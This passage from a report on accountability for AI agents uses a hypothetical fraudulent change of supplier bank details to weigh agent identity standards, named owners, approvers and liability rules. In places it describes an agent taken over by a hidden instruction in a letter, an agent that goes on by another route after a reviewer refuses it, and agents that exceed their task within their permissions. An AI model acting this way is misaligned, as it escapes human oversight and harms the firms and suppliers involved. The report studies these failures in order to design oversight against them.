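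Nian and colleagues built the scanner and Aegis themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet used the whole approach to audit a real system from start to finish. The 8.3 milliseconds excludes the time a person spends on a held request, which will usually be longer.

When the records are missing altogether, methods such as implicit execution tracing can sometimes recover who wrote what, but they can't restore a field nobody recorded or show that a surviving entry is genuine.

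### Where the standards stand

Several people are trying to fill the gaps in token exchange through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and a draft lapses after about six months unless renewed.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the existing standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for extending, disclosing or checking the chain. Their draft of 15 June, which expires on 17 December 2026, defines six ways to do so. Some disclose the full chain and others only part of it, so a company could show that a task came through an approved contractor without listing every agent involved.

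*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more modest problem that different kinds of token represent actors differently. The April version, which expired on 1 November, proposes one consistent form and a way to mark each actor's entity type. In a companion draft on "actor receipts", McGuinness describes this proposal as intentionally narrow. The proposal identifies the subject and the visible actors, and specifies how the current actor proves that it holds the right key.

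A broader IETF draft called AIMS combines SPIFFE identities with OAuth and ties each agent to its owner. Otsuka and colleagues report that its security considerations section still read "TODO Security" in April 2026. All of these are proposals by individuals, and a firm that builds on one now may have to rebuild later.

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out ideas for a possible project at its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from later denying an action. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned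 demonstration project.

In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence") still described the project as potential and invited further comments. The centre had published a summary of the responses but no implementation guidelines. In a post based on those responses, NIST remarks that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. Shared accounts are one of the older problems.

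### Whether the technology already exists

Reid and colleagues are confident in mature standards, while Otsuka and colleagues find that no deployed protocol can prove authority at the third or fourth handover. The two groups are mostly writing about different settings, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Reid and colleagues' claim is about a single organisation that governs every agent. That organisation runs the server that issues all the tokens, so it can write the full chain into each token and keep one log. Its investigators don't need a mathematical proof of what their own server did. Otsuka and colleagues consider a task that passes from one company to a second and then a third, where each has to rely on records that somebody else produced. They also set a higher standard by asking for cryptographic proof, not just a reliable record.

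Reid and colleagues ask for much more when several companies share an environment. The companies need a shared system of identities and a log that no participant can secretly alter, and each must sign the record of its own agents' actions. Reid and colleagues also note that the software needed to make different vendors' identity systems work together "has no clear institutional home yet". Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point.

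Reid and colleagues think companies can join up their records if they agree on common rules, whereas Otsuka and colleagues say engineering alone will not close the gaps and call for basic research. Reid and colleagues seem closer to the truth about the chain itself, because the IETF drafts are mainly attempts to agree on formats. Otsuka and colleagues are more convincing about intent. If a hidden instruction in a letter takes over an agent, the agent's credentials remain valid and every signature is correct, but the agent is no longer doing what its principal wanted.

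Dana's case is easier than most because her task left the firm and came back. The assistant agent could give the other company a signed reference to task T-501, and the payments agent could refuse any outside request without one. The firm could then connect the request to Dana's task, even if it never saw what happened in between.

Attribution would be harder if the assistant agent had found a stranger's agent online. Reid and colleagues think attribution fails where nobody has the authority to issue identities, since an agent that causes harm can return under another name. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose that agents in such settings create their own cryptographic identifiers, each tied for a limited time to a responsible person. That could help with agents whose owners want to be identifiable, but a firm would still have to refuse to deal with any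 others.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone that date to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. A company should therefore check the current timetable.

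The payments agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Act would not oblige Dana's firm to log the agent's actions even if the firm were in the EU. Logs of high-risk systems must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists the required fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Those systems' logs must identify the people who verified each result. For other high-risk systems, a log could probably satisfy Article 12 without showing on whose behalf an agent acted.

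### Privacy, cost and other companies' logs

A log with Dana's name on every task also shows her employer how many queries she handles and how long each one takes. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest hiding parts of the record, encrypting it or limiting who can read it, but they have not shown which of these methods would leave enough information for an audit.

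Tokens can reduce the problem between companies. Jones and colleagues recommend including only the necessary information in a token, and allow it to identify a user by a pseudonym. The other company could receive a token for `user-7f3a`, and only Dana's firm would know who that was. The conflict is harder to avoid inside the firm. Otsuka and colleagues write that an investigator needs to connect events across agents and over time, while privacy depends on keeping those events unlinked.

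The time and staff needed to keep these records are likely to cost more than the computing. Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict identity requirements can push legitimate agents into channels with no logging, much as slow registration leads medical students to borrow logins. They cite a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. A firm may therefore be better off keeping adequate records of all its agents than perfect records of half.

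The other company may also refuse to share its log, or may have deleted it. Reid and colleagues explain that signing a record proves only that the company committed itself to that account, not that the action happened. This still helps in a dispute, because the company cannot later produce a different version. Dana's firm would do best to settle in the contract what both sides must record, how long they must keep it and who may see it. Nian and colleagues list a few questions the firm could ask any supplier of agents, one for each of their five dimensions and another about what happens when logs are missing.

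Even a complete record can't identify a decisive step if there wasn't one. But it would show that the finance manager gave the payments agent permission to change bank details, and that nobody phoned the supplier.

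## Roles that leave someone answerable

With a better log, the firm would have identified the finance manager, but only after the money was gone. Dennis Thompson wants organisations to make people responsible for such weaknesses earlier. When individuals can't be blamed for all of the harm, he would appoint someone to oversee the structure that led to the failure.

### Responsibility for the structure

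Thompson calls this design responsibility. One could apply it by looking for whoever designed the faulty arrangement, but he expects that search to run into the problem of many hands again. Organisations take shape over years, and some of the people who shaped them have left. The people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. For example, the person who let svc-finance change any supplier's details may have retired, and an administrator who worries about the account today cannot close it.

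Thompson therefore focuses on future failures. The organisation appoints particular people to monitor its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this work, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. A role can shrink a normative gap in this way because, although perhaps nobody had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the first loss, an overseer whose job gives her both can't claim she lacked them when a second loss occurs.

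The overseer must be independent and knowledgeable. These requirements match the two excuses of compulsion and ignorance, and they are hard to meet together because much of what an overseer needs to know comes from years inside the organisation and from colleagues who confide in her as a friend. The finance manager knows exactly how people use svc-finance, but she has a target to meet. An outside auditor has no such target but may never hear about the account.

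Thompson finds the same tension in the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. The US agency that regulated offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it. Some of its officials were corrupt, but he thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety anyway. The government later split the agency into three, which removed one conflict, but the people who know enough to regulate drilling still come from the same circles as the people they regulate. Thompson proposes a citizens' council that works beside the experts and can challenge them.

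He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding hands, which also raises the question of who will oversee the overseers. His best answer comes from a plan to reform the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave top ratings to risky products because the banks selling those products were paying them. The US Senate backed a plan, later dropped, for an independent board to choose which agency rated each product. The board would not have duplicated the agencies' work by rating products itself. Similarly, an internal auditor at Dana's firm could test the people who approve payments without approving any herself.

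### A named owner for each agent

Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. This prevents finance and IT from each thinking the other is in charge. It also helps when no single step caused the harm, because the firm can question the owner without first finding someone whose action was decisive.

The name in the register should be a person's. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is less strict and allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If the register lists the finance department, everyone in finance can assume that a colleague is watching the agent. Somebody also still has to own any supervising agent it lists.

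Ownership can also lapse when people change jobs. Reid and colleagues suggest time limits for sub-agents, so that they shut themselves down if the agent that started them is gone. The same rule would suit an agent whose human owner has left and not been replaced.

An owner should answer for how she set up and supervised the agent. Making her answer for every act would only move the account-holder rule to a new person. IMDA describes how the accounting firm PwC divides the work for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system suits its purpose and that people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and staff check each draft before they use it. If a wrong figure gets through, the reviewer has to explain why she missed it, and the owner has to explain whether the reviewer was in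 a position to catch it.

### Owners for accounts and handovers

The owner of the payments agent controls only one of the five users of svc-finance, so the account needs an owner too. The account's owner would decide who may use it and remove users who no longer should. Until she gives each user a separate login, the records still won't show which of them took an action. Closing the account would probably be the most useful thing she could do.

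Someone needs to be answerable for each handover because an instruction can change on its way between two well-run agents. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, treats each handover as a new obligation that both agents must sign. Each agent has a "passport" that records how well it performed and how well it chose the agents it delegated to. Under this system, the correspondence company's agent would have to sign the words "replace bank details", and the payments agent could not later claim to have received something else.

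An agent with a bad passport might lose business, but the supplier would still have nobody to talk to. Each signature therefore needs a person who answers for it. The sender's owner can answer for whether the instruction stayed within the original request, and the receiver's owner can answer for whether her agent checked that the sender was entitled to ask.

Signed handovers protect only those who use them, a weakness that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) acknowledges in its own design for controlling agents. A sub-agent started outside the approved interface has no delegated credential, so it is not bound by the limits such a credential would impose. Other participants in the scheme will refuse to deal with it, but the firm is protected only if its payments agent also refuses unsigned requests.

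### Approvers who can refuse, permit and stop

An approver decides on particular actions before they take effect. If she can only refuse, a genuine change of bank details may fail because nobody had the power to put it through. For this reason, the results on elected dictatorships favour giving one person the power to decide a matter either way. Reid and colleagues add the power to intervene once work has started. A reviewer should be able to stop an agent, pause the whole workflow, withdraw access to a tool and undo actions that are not yet final.

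Refusing a single request may not stop an agent. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, refused several requests from an agent. The agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. When an approver at Dana's firm refuses a change, the finance system should therefore lock that supplier's bank details until a person unlocks them. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when no supervisor can be reached, which does little harm here because most suppliers can wait a day.

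A log can show who approved an action, but not whether they thought about it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, makes this point about people who override an automated decision, because the record looks the same whether or not they exercised judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that its design cannot prevent careless approvals, and compares the approver to anyone who signs a document unread. The comparison is fair to someone who had time to read, but much less so to someone with 300 documents to sign by the evening.

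### What repeated approval does to scrutiny

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers become less careful with practice. They studied 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents on the software platform GitHub, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each done at least ten. They ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups.

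| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing each reviewer's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers began approving more often, and 28% less often.

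Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient, since approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects. This makes habituation plausible but does not establish it, because the agents received updates during 2025 and the study did not measure the quality of their code. If the code improved, approving more of it was sensible. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve.

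More direct evidence shows that people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems. Since the collection contains only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to problems. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

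Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. So how a firm designs the approver's job may well matter, though this finding doesn't show how much.

Part of designing the role is calculating how many requests one person can check. An administrator with 300 requests and a working day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. If checking one properly takes a five-minute phone call, she needs 25 hours for all 300, but only 50 minutes for ten. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed it, the firm must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or find more reviewers.

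The firm also needs to know whether its approver is still checking the agent's actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify those actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. Both measures are ambiguous. Few rejections may mean that the agent works well, and slow responses may mean only that requests sat in a queue. Queuing is probably why the median response time in the GitHub study rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience.

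A better test, from Reid and colleagues, is to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If the administrator catches two out of five false requests in a normal week and all five when she has a free afternoon, the firm has learned that her workload is the problem.

### Fresh authority for each risky step

The payments agent acted in November on a general permission that the finance manager had granted in August. The firm could make such permissions expire, in addition to checking them repeatedly as Reid and colleagues recommend. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that agents in high-stakes work receive permission only when they need it and only for as long as the task lasts.

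IMDA gives an example from Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If the agent overpays within the ceiling, the director can at least explain why she set it there, whereas nobody may remember why the svc-finance account can change every supplier's details.

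Asking a person at every step would bring back the problem of 300 requests. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions usually approve rules and leave individual acts to those rules. It defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. At the edge of the envelope the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing. When it is uncertain whether an action *a* belongs inside, the agent may go ahead only if

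Pr(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. There are four kinds of condition, which for the supplier payment might be that the agent has understood the request, that documents support it, that the firm's procedure has been followed and that the person asking has the authority. Suppose the threshold is 90% for drafting a reply and 99.9% for changing bank details. An agent that is 97% sure may send the draft but must ask about the details.

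The formula is reliable only if the probability put into it is accurate, and a language model that has misread a letter may still assign a high probability to its reading. For bank details, it is safer to have the finance system enforce a fixed rule, such as no change without a recorded phone call. IMDA also prefers limits built into the system to instructions that an agent might not follow. Whichever rule is used, somebody has to approve it, and that person can answer for it.

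Fresh authorisation can still fail if the approver sees the permission but not its purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that agents can exceed their task while staying within their permissions. An administrator might reasonably answer yes to "Allow payments-agent to update supplier records?" She would probably hesitate if the prompt also showed that Dana had asked only for someone to clear some queries.

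### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a user could reasonably audit agents several steps down a long chain. By default, they would have liability follow the contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A can claim against B for C's mistake, and B can claim against C. No one can escape liability by blaming a subcontractor, but A may still have to trace the failure to work B was responsible for.

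They propose "liability firebreaks" for such chains. At a point that the contracts fix in advance, an agent must do one of two things:

1. accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or
2. halt and ask the human principal for new authority.

In practice the agent's operator would have to accept the liability, since the agent cannot. This could close a normative gap for compensation, because the operator has agreed to pay even if nobody was at fault. It would not close a gap for blame, and an operator that pays may still be unable to explain what happened.

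If the firm puts a firebreak where Dana's task passes to the correspondence company, and that company accepts liability, the firm can claim its £40,000 without proving which later agent went wrong. But the later agents include the firm's own payments agent, which the correspondence company cannot inspect or control. The company is unlikely to insure the firm at a low price against losses caused by the firm's own failure to make a phone call.

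Halting is more realistic in a chain that loops back like this. But the request for new authority would then go to Dana, because she is the human who set the task. She knows nothing about the bank details and has no authority to change them. A firebreak therefore needs a rule about which person receives the request.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to who can best prevent, monitor or control each risk. The company that provides an agent would answer for acts outside its authorised scope and for missing logs. The platform would answer for negligent login security, among other things. The account holder would answer mainly for deliberate misuse, such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning. This is fairer than the account-holder rule, and fairer to operators than a firebreak. But victims must find out what went wrong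 before they know whom to claim against. Companies with logs and lawyers can do that, but a small supplier may be better off with a firebreak. *Delegation Rights* also suggests that high-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help if the operator behind a firebreak went bankrupt.

### Whether a named owner is only a scapegoat

All these roles are open to the objection that a company will name someone in a register, give her no real say, and dismiss her when an agent fails, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

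Even a senior official can be responsible for a job without having the authority to do it. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating US intelligence. Thompson notes that the new director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

By Thompson's criteria, an owner without power or information has good excuses for a failure. Responsibility stays with whoever withheld those things, so appointing her is unfair and doesn't close the gap it was supposed to close. The firm can still dismiss her, even if her excuses are good. She needs to be able to prove them, so when the firm records her name, it should also record what power and information she had.

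Making someone the owner of the payments agent is fair only if she can stop it, cut its permissions and refuse new uses without asking anyone who depends on its output. She must see the instructions it receives, the documents behind them and any complaints from suppliers. Her other work must leave her time to review them, and she needs a deputy for when she is away. If a superior overrules her, she should be able to demand the order in writing, as a British accounting officer can.

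Given all this, the objection is much weaker. It also tends to assume that whoever has to explain a failure should be punished for it. The 11 September commission declined to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks this weakened its proposals, because investigators who don't establish who decided what can't tell whether an official neglected her job or the job was impossible, and so whether to change the person or the post. He adds that they can find this out without disciplining anyone.

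### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's framework is the most detailed official guidance on these roles. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. The version that IMDA published in May asks organisations to:

- divide responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and settle outside companies' obligations by contract;
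- give each agent a unique identity and record whether it is acting independently or for a particular person;
- stop users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves;
- require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments;
- audit whether that approval remains effective.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, as Chan explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for the law firm Bird & Bird, but organisations are legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it.

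On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance lists accountability gaps among the risks. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions and strictly limit what AI agents may do. Reid and colleagues recommend a named person for every agent, but their report for the Australian government does not set policy.

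There is little evidence that such roles work. IMDA's case studies describe who does what at PwC, Terminal 3 and other companies, and the companies supplied much of the material. The case studies do not measure whether explanations became easier to get after a failure, or whether failures became rarer. The Postman survey is a small reason for caution, because the group of companies that more often named owners also more often let agents share ordinary credentials.

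The case for these roles therefore rests mostly on reasoning, experience with human organisations and evidence about how approval goes wrong. Better evidence would not be hard to get. A large company could give half of its agents named owners with a protected hour a week, leave the rest as they are, and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

### The designs compared

| Design | Evidential gap | Normative gap | Assignment gap |
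|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer of the structure | Can order better records for next time | Narrows it for repeated failures | Closes it for fixing the structure |
| Named owner for each agent | Shows whom to ask, not what happened | Narrows it if she has power, information and time | Closes it for set-up and supervision |
| Owner for each shared account | Stays open until users have separate logins | Narrows it for decisions about access | Closes it for who may use the account |
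| Owner for each handover | Closes it for what one agent asked of another, if both sign | Narrows it if owners can check instructions | Closes it for checking instructions |
| Approver who can refuse, permit and stop | Shows who approved, not whether she looked | Narrows it if her workload is manageable | Closes it for the actions she reviews |
| Fresh authorisation | Shows whose authority the agent had at the time | Narrows it if the person sees the purpose | Closes it only if requests go to a named person |
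| Liability firebreak | Stays open, but matters less for compensation | Closes it for compensation, not for blame | Closes it for who pays |

No design closes all three gaps, and the normative gap is the hardest to close completely. Roles can give people the knowledge and power that make it fair to blame them, but a loss can still occur when the person in charge has both and uses them well.

### The supplier payment with new roles

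Dana's firm does not need all seven designs for every agent. The one that drafts monthly reports can manage with an owner. For changes to bank details, the firm might assign these roles:

| Person | Role | What she answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Principal for her own tasks | What she asked for |
| Finance manager | Owner of the payments agent and of requests reaching it from outside | Its permissions, its checks on who is asking, and suppliers' complaints |
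| Head of IT | Owner of svc-finance | Moving the three agents to separate accounts, and the administrators to their own logins |
| Head of finance | Owner of the handover to the correspondence company | What the contract lets that company's agent ask for, and who pays for its mistakes |
| One administrator, with the other as deputy | Approver of changes to bank details | Reading the letter and telephoning the supplier |
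| Internal auditor | Overseer of the arrangement | Testing the approver with false requests and reporting weaknesses to the board |

The administrator handles at most ten requests a day, and the rest wait. She can approve a change, refuse it or pause the payments agent. The finance manager has targets to meet and may press her to hurry, so the administrator can take a dispute to the auditor. The auditor does not work in finance, so the manager has to show her the logs and the complaints.

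On 3 November, the correspondence company's agent again asks the payments agent to replace the details for supplier 4471. The payments agent has no new authority to make the change, so it holds the request. The administrator opens the letter, sees that it came from a different supplier, and refuses. The finance manager asks the correspondence company's named owner why its agent misread the letter.

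Now suppose the letter is from the right supplier and the administrator calls the number already on file. The supplier's bookkeeper reads out an account number with two digits swapped, and it matches the letter because he typed that too. The £40,000 goes to a stranger. Everyone at the firm, including the administrator, did their job. The finance manager still has to take the supplier's call, and this time she can explain what each person checked.
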